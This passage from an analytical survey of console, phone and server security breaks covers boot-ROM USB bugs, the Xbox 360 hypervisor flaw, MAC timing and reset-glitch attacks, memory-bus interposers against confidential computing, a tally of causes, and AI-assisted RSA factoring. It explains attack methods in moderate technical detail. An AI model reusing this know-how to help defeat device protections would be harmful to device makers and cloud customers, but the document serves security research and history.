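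Hatleback, Dormann and Manion of CERT/CC list Apple's A5 through A11 chips, used in the iPhone 4S through the iPhone X, as affected. They know of no practical fix because SecureROM is read-only, and the only certain remedy is to buy a different device. The consequences are milder than on the Switch. An attacker needs physical access to the phone, any changes disappear when it restarts, and the attacker cannot access data that a separate processor protects with the owner's passcode or fingerprint.

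Apple had fixed the bug in iBoot before anyone exploited it in SecureROM, where Apple could not fix it. SecureROM shares most of its code with iBoot, a later program in the chain of trust that Apple can update. According to Habr, axi0mX found the flaw in the summer of 2018 by comparing versions of iBoot from a test release of iOS 12, so Apple's fix helped reveal it. Nintendo had likewise tightened the 3DS's signature parser in firmware but left the boot ROM unchanged.

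### Recovery modes on other chips

Samsung's Exynos chips had a flaw similar to those in the Switch and the iPhone. fredericb.info's *exynos-usbdl* (2020) describes an arithmetic overflow that let anyone with a USB cable overwrite the boot ROM's memory before it checked a signature. Chips by Amlogic, which makes processors for television boxes, also had bugs of this kind, although Amlogic's engineers had clearly thought about attackers. fredericb.info's *amlogic-usbdl* (2021) describes random delays, comparisons that always take the same time, and success codes that a single flipped bit cannot produce. These defenses protect against glitches and timing attacks, but not against USB code that writes data to the wrong place.

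The Tegra X1's successor, the X2, which Temkin believed was free of the Switch bug, has an unpatchable flaw of its own in its USB recovery mode. Katze presented the flaw at the Chaos Communication Congress in the talk *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain*. It affects every X2, including those in Tesla's Autopilot 2 and 2.5. Katze first needed fault injection to read the boot ROM and then found the software bug in its code.

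Apple's next chips, the A12 and A13, lasted longer, until the security firm Paradigm Shift released the usbliter8 exploit in June 2026. iClarified's *Unpatchable BootROM Exploit 'usbliter8' Released for iPhone XS Through iPhone 11* (2026) calls it the first publicly documented flaw in Apple's boot ROM since checkm8. This time the cause is partly in the hardware. Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips* explains that the attack combines a fault in the USB controller with a wrong setting in SecureROM.

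This part of the boot ROM fails so often because it has to receive software before it can check the signature, and the check can't prevent attacks on the code that receives it. Reading a few kilobytes from flash memory is simple, but USB is a complicated protocol in which the other side can send many types of requests, in an unexpected order and with false lengths. Manufacturers accept the risk because without a recovery mode they would have to throw away devices with damaged software.

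### The Xbox 360: a number checked only in part

Like the PlayStation 3, the Xbox 360 had a hypervisor. Games needed Microsoft's signature, and the hypervisor kept all executable code encrypted and read-only. Attackers broke the console three times between 2006 and 2011, each time through a different kind of error.

The first break was a logic error in the Xbox 360 hypervisor. A game calls a hypervisor function by its number. The hypervisor checks that the number is not too high, then looks up the function's address in a table. Anonymous Hacker (2007) explains in *Xbox 360 Hypervisor Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* that the number had 64 bits but the check covered only the lower 32. In decimal, this is like checking only the last two digits, so that 70,012 passes as 12 and the hypervisor then goes to entry 70,012.

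On most computers this would have led to a random place in memory, but on the Xbox 360 the upper part of an address also determined whether the processor decrypted the data and checked its hash. With the right upper bits, the hypervisor read its table from unprotected memory, which an attacker could change. The encryption and hashing worked correctly, but the bug made the hypervisor bypass them.

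Microsoft introduced the error in an update on 31 October 2006, nearly a year after the Xbox 360 went on sale. The hackers had a working attack 16 days later, and Microsoft released a fix on 9 January 2007, six days after receiving the details. According to icode4.coffee's *Hacking the Xbox 360 Hypervisor Part 2*, the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, probably caused the error. If so, Microsoft's programmers may have written the check correctly.

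### The Xbox 360: a MAC guessed byte by byte

Owners who had installed the correction wanted to go back to one of the two faulty versions. Slides from the University of Arizona describe this as a circular problem. Owners could install an old version if they knew their console's secret key, but they could read the key only while running an old version.

The attackers got around this circular dependency by altering an early start-up program. It contained a counter that the console used to determine which versions were too old to run. Changing the counter was easy, but it invalidated a 16-byte MAC, and nobody could calculate the new one without the key. The MAC has 2^128 possible values, far too many to try.

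The console compared the MAC with the correct value one byte at a time and stopped at the first difference. A correct first byte therefore lengthened the check by about 2,200 microseconds, according to Free60's *Timing Attack*. An attacker could try up to 256 values for the first byte, keep the one that took longest, and go on to the second. Finding all 16 bytes this way would take at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 attempts, or 2,048 on average. At about two seconds per attempt, the average would be 68 minutes. Free60 reports a typical time of 70 minutes.

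This is the only one of the three breaks caused by a cryptographic mistake. The attack uses a side channel, so it belongs to class (e) by method of attack. But the engineers should have followed a standard rule for using MACs, which is to compare every byte before deciding so that the timing reveals nothing. The break therefore belongs to class (b) when classified by the engineers' mistake.

The function that compared the bytes was memcmp, which Nintendo should have used on the Wii. It would have been safe there because anyone could calculate the correct hash from the software, so the comparison time revealed nothing secret. An attacker doesn't know the correct value of a MAC, however, and the time memcmp takes can help reveal it. The two engineering teams had similar tasks that needed different functions, and each team chose the wrong one.

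Microsoft corrected the start-up program in a later model. Older consoles still had the faulty version at the end of 2007, although hackers on the forum where the attack began thought an update could replace it and burn a fuse to disable the old version. A forged MAC let owners choose which of Microsoft's kernels to run, but every kernel still needed Microsoft's RSA signature, so the timing leak would have been of very little use without the logic error in two of those kernels.

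### The Xbox 360: a pulse on the reset line

Microsoft later blocked both faulty kernels by adding their hashes to the start-up code, and for a long time nobody found another hole in the hypervisor. In 2011, the hackers GliGli and Tiros attacked the hardware instead. They explain in Free60's *The Xbox 360 reset glitch hack* that a very short pulse on the processor's reset line, while the processor is running slowly, makes it execute some instructions wrongly instead of restarting it. If the pulse comes while the console is comparing the hash of the next program with the expected one, the check often passes even if the hashes differ, and the console runs the program regardless of what it contains.

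On average one attempt in four succeeded, so the attack usually worked within a few minutes on a console that kept restarting itself. The hash function and the code that compared the hashes were both sound, and the cause of the break was physical.

Two older weaknesses made the attack more useful. On the slim model, the first part of the start-up program did not check the fuses that record which versions Microsoft has withdrawn, so an attacker could always go back to a version that was easy to glitch, and Microsoft could not prevent this with an update. Microsoft had also encrypted the next part with RC4, using a key unique to each console. Like AES-GCM on Samsung's phones, RC4 xors the data with a random-looking stream. The hackers guessed that the program began with the same instructions as on the older model, whose code they had. They xored those instructions with the encrypted ones to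 recover the beginning of the stream, then used it to encrypt a few instructions of their own, which read out the key. RC4 had allowed such changes on the first Xbox too, but there Microsoft relied on it to detect them. On the Xbox 360 Microsoft relied on the hash instead, and that check failed only because of the pulse.

Physical attacks also get cheaper. The early version of the Xbox 360 glitch attack needed an extra programmable chip. Positive Labs' *Xbox 360 security in details* describes how a hobbyist worked on removing that need. The console already had a small controller for its buttons and fans, which was connected to the reset line. Microsoft had not signed the controller's software, so owners could reprogram it to carry out the glitch. The resulting method, RGH3, is now the most common way to modify an Xbox 360.

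Nintendo's Wii U was broken by a similar mixture within weeks of its release in November 2012. Its main processor verified a program's signature, decrypted the program in place and then jumped to its beginning. In *Console Hacking 2013*, comex, marcan42 and svenpeter42 (2013) describe waiting until the processor had decrypted the first instruction, then overwriting it from the console's other processor, which they already controlled in the mode that runs old Wii games. The console therefore ran something other than the program whose valid signature it had checked. The PlayStation 3 had the same kind of logic error, because it read programs once to run them and again to verify them. To get the Wii U's keys, the team used a reset pulse of an unusual length, which left the processor running but skipping instructions. They had it write out each part of the keys four times and pieced the results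 together by hand.

### The Xbox One: twelve years and two voltage drops

Microsoft's engineers knew about the earlier breaks when they designed the Xbox One, released in November 2013. They designed it to trust nothing outside the processor chip and put a separate security processor on that chip to control start-up. According to 3mdeb's report on Tony Chen's talk, each key is available only at the stage that needs it and then disappears. The console decrypts a game and re-encrypts it with a different key before putting it in working memory. It also records a hash of every program in the chain of trust and uses fuses to block old versions.

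Microsoft could also replace most of the system. According to RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the keys changed from version to version, so breaking one version did not let an attacker decrypt the next. The only exception was the security processor's boot ROM, which contained about 19 kilobytes of code that Microsoft had reviewed heavily and hardened against physical attacks with random delays and redundant checks. In 2019, Chen pointed out that hackers had not managed to enable piracy or cheating on the Xbox One or the PlayStation 4 in almost six years.

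The boot ROM held out until March 2026, more than twelve years after the launch, when Markus Gaasedelen presented an attack called Bliss. It uses two brief drops in the chip's supply voltage during one start-up. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* describes their effects:

- The first makes the security processor skip the code that switches on memory protection. From then on, it can execute data as if it were a program.
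- The second disturbs the copying of the next program's header, which comes from flash memory and which the attacker can change. The processor loses its place and continues in the attacker's data.

Each glitch works about once in a hundred attempts, so both work together about once in 10,000. The Xbox 360 glitch worked one time in four, which made it 2,500 times more reliable. The 1 in 10,000 rate applies only once the timing is right, and finding that timing took millions of restarts. Gaasedelen could not watch the code run and had to infer its progress from the chip's power use and its access to flash memory.

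The attacker's code takes over before the chip derives any keys or checks any signature, so Microsoft's requirement that the next program carry both an RSA and an elliptic-curve signature did not stop the attack. Bliss therefore belongs entirely to class (e).

Pure Xbox reports that the attack works only on the 2013 Xbox One, not on the later One S and One X. *Hardening With Hardware* (Weston, 2018), a Microsoft presentation, lists protection against glitches among the One X's features, so Microsoft had apparently strengthened this part of the design at least eight years before anyone demonstrated the attack.

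It is too early to say whether Microsoft met its target of $600 per console. Bliss currently needs several hardware modifications and a great deal of patience. TechSpot mentions speculation that someone will package it as an add-on chip, as happened with the Xbox 360. That might bring the cost under $600, though pirates have little left to gain because newer consoles have largely replaced the Xbox One. But one success is enough to decrypt firmware and games, so the cost per console does not matter for secrets that consoles share.

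The Xbox One break counts against the thesis, but the time it took lends the thesis some support. Attackers found no usable mistake in the console's cryptography or start-up code, and they needed twelve years to break it. Weaker motive may explain part of the delay, since Microsoft let owners run home-made programs in a developer mode, much as Sony had with OtherOS. Still, the Xbox 360 suggests that attackers turn to glitches when they find nothing easier in the software.

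### Tapping the memory of servers

Chen's team assumed that an attacker could read and change everything in the console's working memory. The makers of server processors also promised to protect data from whoever runs the machine, but they assumed that an attacker would lack this access to memory. Three groups of attacks in 2025 exploited that assumption in confidential computing, the technology that EntrySign had already undermined on AMD processors. Intel's versions are SGX, which protects part of a program, and TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine.

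All three attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory.

| Attack | Equipment | Memory | Products broken | What the interposer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | under €50 | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | redirects and replays data |
| WireTap | up to $1,000 | DDR4 | Intel SGX | records data |
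| TEE.fail | under $1,000 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | records data |

The cost figures for the first two come from KU Leuven and Keysight (2025). Researchers at KU Leuven built Battering RAM with colleagues in Birmingham, and researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed both WireTap and TEE.fail. CyberInsider notes that the TEE.fail team used second-hand parts. Huang had used a home-made board for the same kind of work on the first Xbox.

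TEE.fail is the most serious of the three because it works on the newest processors. The Hacker News (2025) reports that it defeats AMD's Ciphertext Hiding, a feature that stops other software on the server from reading the encrypted memory. An interposer reads the same encrypted data from the wires. The attacker must also control the server's operating system (Schneier on Security, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025), but the company that runs the server already has that control. The researchers extracted the keys that sign attestation reports. Someone with such a key can sign a report stating that an unprotected machine is protected. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker can also use these keys to undermine Nvidia's confidential computing on graphics processors.

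### Encryption that always gives the same result

The interposers expose only encrypted data. The three teams exploited two properties of how the processors use the cipher, without breaking the cipher itself.

The encryption is deterministic, meaning that its result depends only on the key, the data and the address in memory. Suppose a program keeps a four-bit secret at a certain address. An attacker who makes software write all 16 possible values there, and records the encrypted form of each, has a dictionary for looking up the secret without learning the encryption key. A dictionary for 128-bit secrets would be impossibly large, but programs often process a long key in small pieces. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) describes the attack as a dictionary for data with few possible values.

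The processors also do not check freshness, so they cannot detect that a block of memory is out of date. If an attacker records an encrypted block and later puts it back, the block decrypts without error. For example, if a program counts wrong passwords in memory, an attacker could reset the count by restoring a block recorded when it was zero. Battering RAM makes this kind of replay possible.

Both gaps exist because the processor doesn't keep a number for each block that changes with every write, which it would need to vary the encryption or detect an old block. A server with one terabyte of memory has about 16 billion blocks of 64 bytes. Eight-byte counters for all of them would take up 125 gigabytes, far more than fits on a chip. They would have to be stored in the same memory as the data, where an attacker could replay them too. The processor would then have to check the counters as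 well, which would slow every access. Early SGX on PCs kept and checked such counters for a small area of memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, connect the change in memory encryption with the move from PC chips to servers that protect whole virtual machines. TechRadar's *Battering down the doors* also describes the change as a trade-off in favour of scalability.

A Hacker News reader quotes Intel as recommending a mode in recent Xeon processors that adds a MAC to each block, for additional protection against attacks such as Battering RAM. A MAC detects altered data but may not detect an old block replayed with its old MAC. It doesn't protect against WireTap and TEE.fail, which don't alter data.

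### Outside the scope

Intel says it still considers physical attacks like TEE.fail out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning any countermeasures. Neither position is new, since according to Keysight the threat models for confidential computing have always excluded physical attacks.

The position is consistent, but it gives customers less protection than they may think they are buying. Kaspersky's *Hacking TEEs in server infrastructure* says the researchers assumed an attacker with full access to the software and hardware. KU Leuven's researchers warn that the data centre's owner has such access, as do its maintenance staff and any government that can compel them. Remote hackers and administrators working from a desk lack it. The KU Leuven researchers add that the attack leaves no trace.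 Confidential computing thus protects customers from most people at a cloud company, but not from the company itself if it is determined to read their data.

Attackers can also exploit gaps of this kind without an interposer. Bad Update, an attack on the Xbox 360 that became public by March 2025, needs no changes to the hardware. The console encrypted one kind of memory and checked it with a hash, but only encrypted another. In the second kind, the hypervisor varied the encryption each time it reassigned a page, but it had only 1,024 variants. According to icode4.coffee, an attacker could use ordinary system functions to get the encrypted form of chosen data, wait until the same variant came up again, and write that encrypted data into memory.

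Microsoft seems to have known that unhashed memory was vulnerable, because the hypervisor hardly ever relied on data stored there. However, one signed program for updating the console used unhashed memory because its working space was slightly larger than 64 kilobytes, and hashed memory came in separate 64-kilobyte blocks. The attacker replaced an address in that working space and went on to take control of the hypervisor.

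### A mistake or a decision

The three server attacks count as bus tapping, class (e), because of how the attackers got in. It is harder to say what the engineers should have done differently. Reusing the same encryption for changing data looks like the mistake Samsung made with its wrapped keys and Sony made with its hard disk, and both of those were cryptographic.

The cases differ in how hard the problem was to avoid and in what the makers had promised. Samsung could have prevented its error with 16 random bytes per key, and its Secure World was meant to withstand the kind of attacker who exploited it. Intel and AMD gave up freshness to protect far more memory at an acceptable speed, and their documents excluded physical attacks. That was a design decision, not an implementation mistake, even if it was the wrong one for customers who distrust the owner of the building. Bad Update is closer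 to a mistake, because Microsoft could have used a safer kind of memory by making the working space slightly smaller.

Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2024) reviewed attacks on circuit boards in *SoK* and found that recent research rarely discusses implementation errors or security architecture. An attack that uses a $50 interposer will naturally appear in a list of hardware attacks, even if encrypting the memory differently would have stopped it.

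## Are cryptographic mistakes the dominant cause? Counting the breaks

Counting causes requires a rule for breaks that fit more than one category. An interposer attack on a server, for example, could count as a physical break because the attacker uses a circuit board, or as the result of a design decision because of what Intel and AMD left out. Counting also requires choosing which break to include for each device, because attackers broke most devices more than once. Within a single year, they broke the PlayStation 3 using a voltage pulse, a USB bug, a loader bug and a repeated nonce.

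### A rule for coding the breaks

The table below follows four rules.

1. A break is a public demonstration that a device runs software its maker did not approve, or gives up a secret it was meant to keep. Hacked disc drives do not count. bushing and colleagues list them for the Wii and the Xbox 360, but a copied disc still holds a genuinely signed game, so the check on the software has not failed.
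2. The class depends on what the engineers should have done differently, not on the attacker's tools. A break is cryptographic, class (b) or (c), if correct use of the algorithm or the key would have stopped it. It belongs to class (d) if a correction elsewhere in the software would have stopped it, and to class (e) if neither would.
3. Each column takes a different break of the same device: the earliest one, the one that let the most owners run unapproved software with the least effort, and the one that no update can repair on devices already sold.
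4. A question mark means that someone could apply these rules and reasonably choose another class.

| Device | First public break | Most harmful break | Unpatchable break |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Xbox | (c) key sent over a wire | (c) the same key | (b) unsuitable hash (?) |
| Wii | (c) keys in leftover memory | (b) hashes compared as text | (b) the same error in boot1 |
| PlayStation 3 | (e) Hotz's voltage pulse | (b) repeated nonce (?) | (b) repeated nonce (?) |
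| Xbox 360 | (d) number checked only in part | (e) pulse on the reset line | (e) the same pulse |
| Nintendo 3DS | not coded | (b) lenient signature parser (?) | (b) the same parser (?) |
| Nintendo Switch | not coded | (d) copy without a limit | (d) the same copy |
| iPhone 4S to X | not coded | (d) address not erased | (d) the same address |
| Xbox One (2013) | (e) two voltage drops | (e) the same attack | (e) the same attack |

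The last column shows four cryptographic breaks, two software bugs and two glitches, a provisional result that people tend to remember. The harm column has the same totals, which is unsurprising because a break that no update can fix has longer to do harm.

The first column is different, with two cryptographic entries, two physical ones and one software bug. It has no entry for the 3DS, the Switch or the iPhone, because hackers had got into all three by other means before they broke the boot ROM. Those earlier attacks were mostly ordinary software exploits, so class (d) would probably lead if the column were complete. It is also hard to decide what counts as a first break. The 2010 slides list the Wii as lasting one month, yet hackers did not demonstrate unsigned code on it until December 2007, about a year after it went on sale. The one-month figure may be based on programs that ran in the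 console's GameCube mode.

Counting devices instead of models would change the result again, because one software bug, in the iPhone, affected more devices than everything else in the table. About 30 million Wiis had the faulty bootloader, but the iPhone entry covers six years of Apple's phones, which sold in far larger numbers than any console.

### Checking the doubtful entries

The Wii is the clearest of the four breaks attributed to cryptographic mistakes, because an attacker who can write to the flash memory needs to exploit only the wrong comparison in boot1.

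The 3DS is harder to classify, because the missing length check in its signature parser can count as either a memory-safety error, class (d), or incorrect RSA signature verification, class (b).

The PlayStation 3 attackers needed both the loader bug and the repeated nonce. Fail0verflow considered the chain of trust broken once they had the loader bug, which they called "only" a bug, so (d) is defensible. The console also arguably does not belong in the column, because Sony's later firmware blocked unofficial code on consoles whose owners installed it. The entry for harm is doubtful too, since the USB stick had already made piracy possible some months earlier.

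In the second version of the first Xbox's chip, by contrast, the weak hash and the jump to address zero were each enough to break the protection, so no single correction would have stopped the break.

There is little doubt that both glitches were physical attacks rather than cryptographic mistakes. Random delays and repeated checks, which Microsoft later used on the Xbox One, might have stopped the Xbox 360 glitch, but they are defences against physical attack. It is hard to argue that the Xbox 360's designers neglected the cryptography.

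| How the eight unpatchable breaks are sorted | Cryptographic | Software | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional sort | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3DS moved to software | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 3DS and PlayStation 3 moved | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3DS, PlayStation 3 and first Xbox moved | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| First Xbox sorted by the attacker's tool (bus tapping) | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Reclassifying a single console removes the cryptographic category's lead. Every reclassification in the table lowers the cryptographic total, and no software or physical entry has an equally good case for being reclassified as cryptographic.

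The count depends as much on which devices are included as on how the breaks are classified. AMD's Milan processors would add one cryptographic break that no update can repair. Samsung's Exynos chips, Amlogic's chips and Nvidia's Tegra X2 would add three software bugs. The tapping of server memory would add a physical attack, and the recent exploit for Apple's A12 and A13 is part software and part hardware. Including all six would give five cryptographic mistakes and five software bugs, before reclassifying any doubtful entries.

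Eight cases are also very few. Even if they were a random sample of all unpatchable breaks, four in eight would give a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 84% for the true share. They are not a random sample, because they are the breaks that became famous.

### Larger counts, mostly of software

Researchers have counted security failures on a larger scale, though seldom in hardware. The classic study is about cash machines. In 1992 hundreds of customers sued British banks over "phantom withdrawals" that they said they had not made, and their lawyers hired the Cambridge researcher Ross Anderson as an expert. The research for his 1993 paper, *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, involved interviewing former bank employees and criminals, analysing victims' statements and searching the literature. Most of the frauds resulted from implementation errors and management failures, and hardly any from code-breaking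 or other technical attacks.

The journal version of *Why Cryptosystems Fail* adds that only two of hundreds of documented failures involved a skilled technical attack. In one, a telephone engineer in Japan recorded card data and PINs from a phone line. In the other, technicians reprogrammed a communications processor to approve every request from a machine where their accomplices were waiting. The three main causes of phantom withdrawals were program bugs, cards stolen in the post, and theft by bank staff, none of which involved cryptography.

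Some of the remaining cases resemble the console breaks. One large London bank wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip but did not tie it to the account number. A thief could replace the account number on his own card with somebody else's and withdraw the victim's money using his own PIN. Another British bank wanted cash machines to check PINs offline, so it issued credit-card PINs whose first and last digits had the same sum as the middle two, and debit-card PINs whose first and third digits had the same sum as the second and fourth. The PIN 4455 passes both tests, so thieves could use it with any stolen card in an offline machine.

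In Anderson's study, "implementation errors" include almost everything that can go wrong in a banking system with a sound cipher, although people often cite the study in support of the thesis about cryptographic mistakes. The result supports Shamir's broader law that attackers bypass cryptography. The same classification problem also arises as with the consoles, since Anderson remarks that the few technical attacks which caused losses could "just as easily be classed as implementation failures".

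Two later studies count software flaws. One, *Why does cryptographic software fail?* by Lazar, Chen and colleagues, examined 269 cryptographic vulnerabilities added to the CVE database, a public catalogue of security flaws, between January 2011 and May 2014. Only 17% were in cryptographic libraries, the shared code that carries out the algorithms, and the other 83% were in applications that used a library wrongly. Because the study covered only cryptographic flaws, it cannot show whether they are common compared with ordinary bugs. But it matches the console record in one respect. Sony computed its signatures with the right equations and AMD implemented CMAC correctly, but both companies' engineers broke the conditions for using those algorithms.

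*You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2021) compared cryptographic errors with memory-safety errors, which Lazar's study could not do. It covered vulnerabilities in eight widely used open-source cryptographic libraries, collected from the US government's vulnerability database, the projects' own records and mailing lists. Memory-safety errors made up 37.2% of the total and cryptographic errors 27.2%, even though the code exists only to do cryptography. Memory-safety errors must outnumber cryptographic ones by a far larger ratio in a whole operating system, where most of the code does something else.

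Neither of these studies covers hardware. The libraries and applications they cover receive updates, and anyone can examine the open-source ones, whereas a boot ROM can't be updated or freely examined. Counting flaws also gives a minor leak the same weight as an exposed signing key. The cash machines Anderson studied are hardware, and banks used tamper-resistant boxes to protect their keys, but most of the failures happened in offices and in the post.

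Binarly's work on test keys in PC firmware comes closer. Binarly found that 8% to 10% of the firmware images contained one. Chau's team used a similar design for software, testing 15 programs for lenient signature checks and finding them in six. Both teams looked for a known mistake in products whether or not anyone had attacked them, so their results don't depend on what interested hackers. The results show that particular cryptographic mistakes are common, but not that they are more common than other errors, because neither team looked for other errors.

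### Why the famous breaks are a biased sample

A list of successful attacks records what attackers found first, which depends on how hard each error was to find. Suppose that a console contains a cryptographic mistake, a software bug and a weakness to glitching, and that attackers would on average need one year, two years and ten years to exploit them. If their progress is random and steady, the rates are 1, 0.5 and 0.1 breaks a year, and the chance that the cryptographic mistake comes first is 1 / 1.6, or about 63%. The software bug comes first in 31% of cases and the glitch in 6%. A survey of many such consoles would conclude that cryptographic mistakes are ten times as important as glitches, although every console had both. If the maker removes the cryptographic mistake, software bugs come first in 83% of cases. (The numbers are invented, but any set of unequal rates has this effect.)

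Attackers also tend to stop once they have what they want. The repeated nonce on the PlayStation 3 might have stayed unknown if fail0verflow had been satisfied with running Linux through the USB bug. A maker that keeps repairing its product therefore ends up with more known errors. The Xbox 360's record includes a logic error, a timing leak and a glitch partly because Microsoft closed the earlier holes, which gave hackers a reason to look for more.

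Attackers' goals also matter. The slides for the 2010 talk include a table of thirteen devices that gives the purpose and side effect of each hack. "Homebrew" means programs that owners write themselves.

| Device | Time to first hack | What the hackers wanted | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 2 | unknown | piracy | none listed |
| dbox2 (television receiver) | 3 months | Linux | free pay TV |
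| GameCube | 12 months | homebrew | piracy |
| First Xbox | 4 months | Linux, homebrew | piracy |
| iPod | under 12 months | Linux | none listed |
| Nintendo DS | 6 months | homebrew | piracy |
| PlayStation Portable | 2 months | homebrew | piracy |
| Xbox 360 | 12 months | Linux, homebrew | leaked keys |
| PlayStation 3 | 4 years, or 12 months after Sony closed it | homebrew, piracy | piracy |
| Wii | 1 month | Linux | piracy |
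| Apple TV | 2 weeks | Linux | piracy |
| iPhone | 11 days | homebrew, removing the SIM lock | piracy |
| iPad | 1 day | homebrew | piracy |

The people who compiled this table wrote homebrew and had an interest in separating their motives from those of pirates. The times are still informative because they correspond so poorly to the strength of the protection. The GameCube, for which the slides list only an encrypted start-up, lasted as long as the Xbox 360, which had a hypervisor, encrypted memory and fuses. The iPhone and the iPad have the same entry for protection, but the iPhone lasted eleven days and the iPad one, presumably because hackers already knew Apple's software.

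Anderson found the same thing with cash machines. In many countries, organised criminals ignored them for years and losses stayed low. When the criminals became interested, the effect was dramatic. A product may have no known breaks only because no determined attacker has tried to break it.

Finally, the public hears about only some failures. Anderson contrasts cryptography with aviation, where investigators from several organisations examine every crash and pilots learn from the results. Companies prefer to keep their security failures quiet. In Britain the minister responsible for banking first put the error rate of cash machines at one transaction in 1.5 million. Under pressure from the lawsuit, the official figure rose in stages to one in 34,000, 44 times as high, and Anderson's guess was one in 10,000. Console hackers, by contrast, like to present their results at conferences, where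 an embarrassing mistake makes a better talk than a routine buffer overflow. That probably makes cryptographic mistakes look more common than they are.

### Three readings of the record

The claim that cryptographic mistakes dominate is stronger when breaks are judged by their consequences than by their frequency. A repeated nonce or a faulty signature check lets any attacker run code as if the maker had signed it. Owners of a PlayStation 3 could install unofficial software from a memory stick, and one forged signature works on every 3DS that uses the same public key. A glitch, by contrast, has to succeed on each console separately, and a software bug usually lasts only until the next update. But a memory-safety bug in the boot ROM is just as bad, as the Switch and the iPhone show. The errors in the table were permanent because of where they were located, which has little to do with whether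 they were cryptographic.

Ordinary software bugs appear to dominate if all breaks are counted, including those that makers repaired. The library study and the continuing search for kernel exploits on the PlayStation 5 both suggest this. Several of the cryptographic breaks also depended on software bugs. Attackers needed control of Android before they could exploit Samsung's reused IVs, and fail0verflow needed the loader bug. But makers expect such bugs, and they build separate security processors and encrypted key stores so that a bug in a game or an operating system will not expose everything. When a cryptographic mistake causes one of those inner defences to fail, it is a little unfair to blame the bug that let the attacker reach it.

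A third possibility is that the causes follow one another. Attackers exploit careless cryptography first because it is easy, then software bugs, and turn to physical attacks when a maker has dealt with both. Microsoft's consoles fit this pattern well. The first Xbox sent its key over a wire and misused two ciphers. The Xbox 360 had a sound hash and signature check, but suffered from a logic error and a timing leak before it fell to a glitch. The Xbox One took attackers twelve years to break, with an attack that required two glitches. Nintendo moved from a wrong comparison on the Wii to a bad parser on the 3DS and then to a USB bug on the Switch, although Nvidia wrote the Switch's boot ROM, so Nintendo was only partly responsible for that last step.

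The sequence does not hold across the industry. AMD used CMAC as a hash in processors up to Zen 5, more than twenty years after Microsoft made the same sort of mistake with TEA. Samsung weakened its key storage between the Galaxy S8 and the S9, and PC makers were still selling computers with test keys in 2024. Physical attacks did not always come later either, since Hotz used a glitch on the PlayStation 3 months before anyone knew about the nonce. The third reading, in which a maker learns from being repeatedly embarrassed by hackers, explains the order of the console breaks better than the other two. But it gives no reason to expect good cryptography from a company whose products have never had serious attackers.

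### Do the algorithms still hold?

All three readings assume that class (a), a failure of the algorithm itself, can be ignored. The table has no entry for it, and *Why Cryptography Is Harder Than It Looks*, an essay on Bruce Schneier's website, gives the old rule of thumb that "practical cryptography is rarely broken through the mathematics". Events in 2026 have made that assumption less safe.

In September, the record for factoring an RSA challenge number was broken twice within 16 days. The previous record, from 2020, was the 829-bit RSA-250. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition first factored the 862-bit RSA-260. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* initially reported that Lu seemed not to have used AI, but kjfriedo's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* credits graphics processors (GPUs) and AI agents.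 Stephen Weis of Anthropic then factored the 896-bit RSA-896 with the help of the AI model Claude. Weis (2026) published the two factors in *RSA-896*, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them.

Neither record needed a new mathematical idea. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Claude adapted existing factoring software to GPUs and that the calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which means roughly 1,100 GPUs were running at once.

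A common formula gives an estimate of how far RSA-260 is from a console's key by converting the length of an RSA key into the length of an equally strong symmetric key. *New RSA number factored* puts RSA-260 at 74 bits. The formula gives about 75 bits for RSA-896, 80 for a 1,024-bit key and 110 for a 2,048-bit key. Each additional bit of symmetric key length doubles the work.

- A 1,024-bit key would take about 2^5, or 32, times as much work as RSA-896. That is nearly 1,000 GPU-years, or a month for 12,000 GPUs.
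- A 2,048-bit key, the length that Nintendo used on the Wii, would take about 2^35 times as much work. That is around a trillion GPU-years.

This agrees with *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026), which reports Weis's view that many organisations with large GPU fleets could now break 1,024-bit keys. Ivezic considers RSA-2048 still out of reach for conventional computers. A device that checks its software against a 1,024-bit key fixed in the chip is therefore no longer safe from a wealthy attacker. The longer keys are safe as long as nobody finds a much better method.

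AI systems have begun to find better attacks on some algorithms. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other is a new attack on AES with a reduced number of rounds, the repeated scrambling steps that make up the cipher. Neither affected any system in use. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) notes that the HAWK attack is easy to verify because it recovers keys for a weaker version of the scheme within hours, while confirming a modest speed-up against AES takes experts. In September, *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* (Ferreira, 2026) reported an attack on RSA without padding that needs less computing power than earlier ones.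 Ferreira described it as not very practical yet, though possibly within reach of a state.

The December announcements went further. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US government bodies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but posed no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that each company's researchers had independently found flaws in the mathematics behind some internet cryptography (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws do not affect the new post-quantum standards, which NIST chose to resist quantum computers. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027 rather than several years later.

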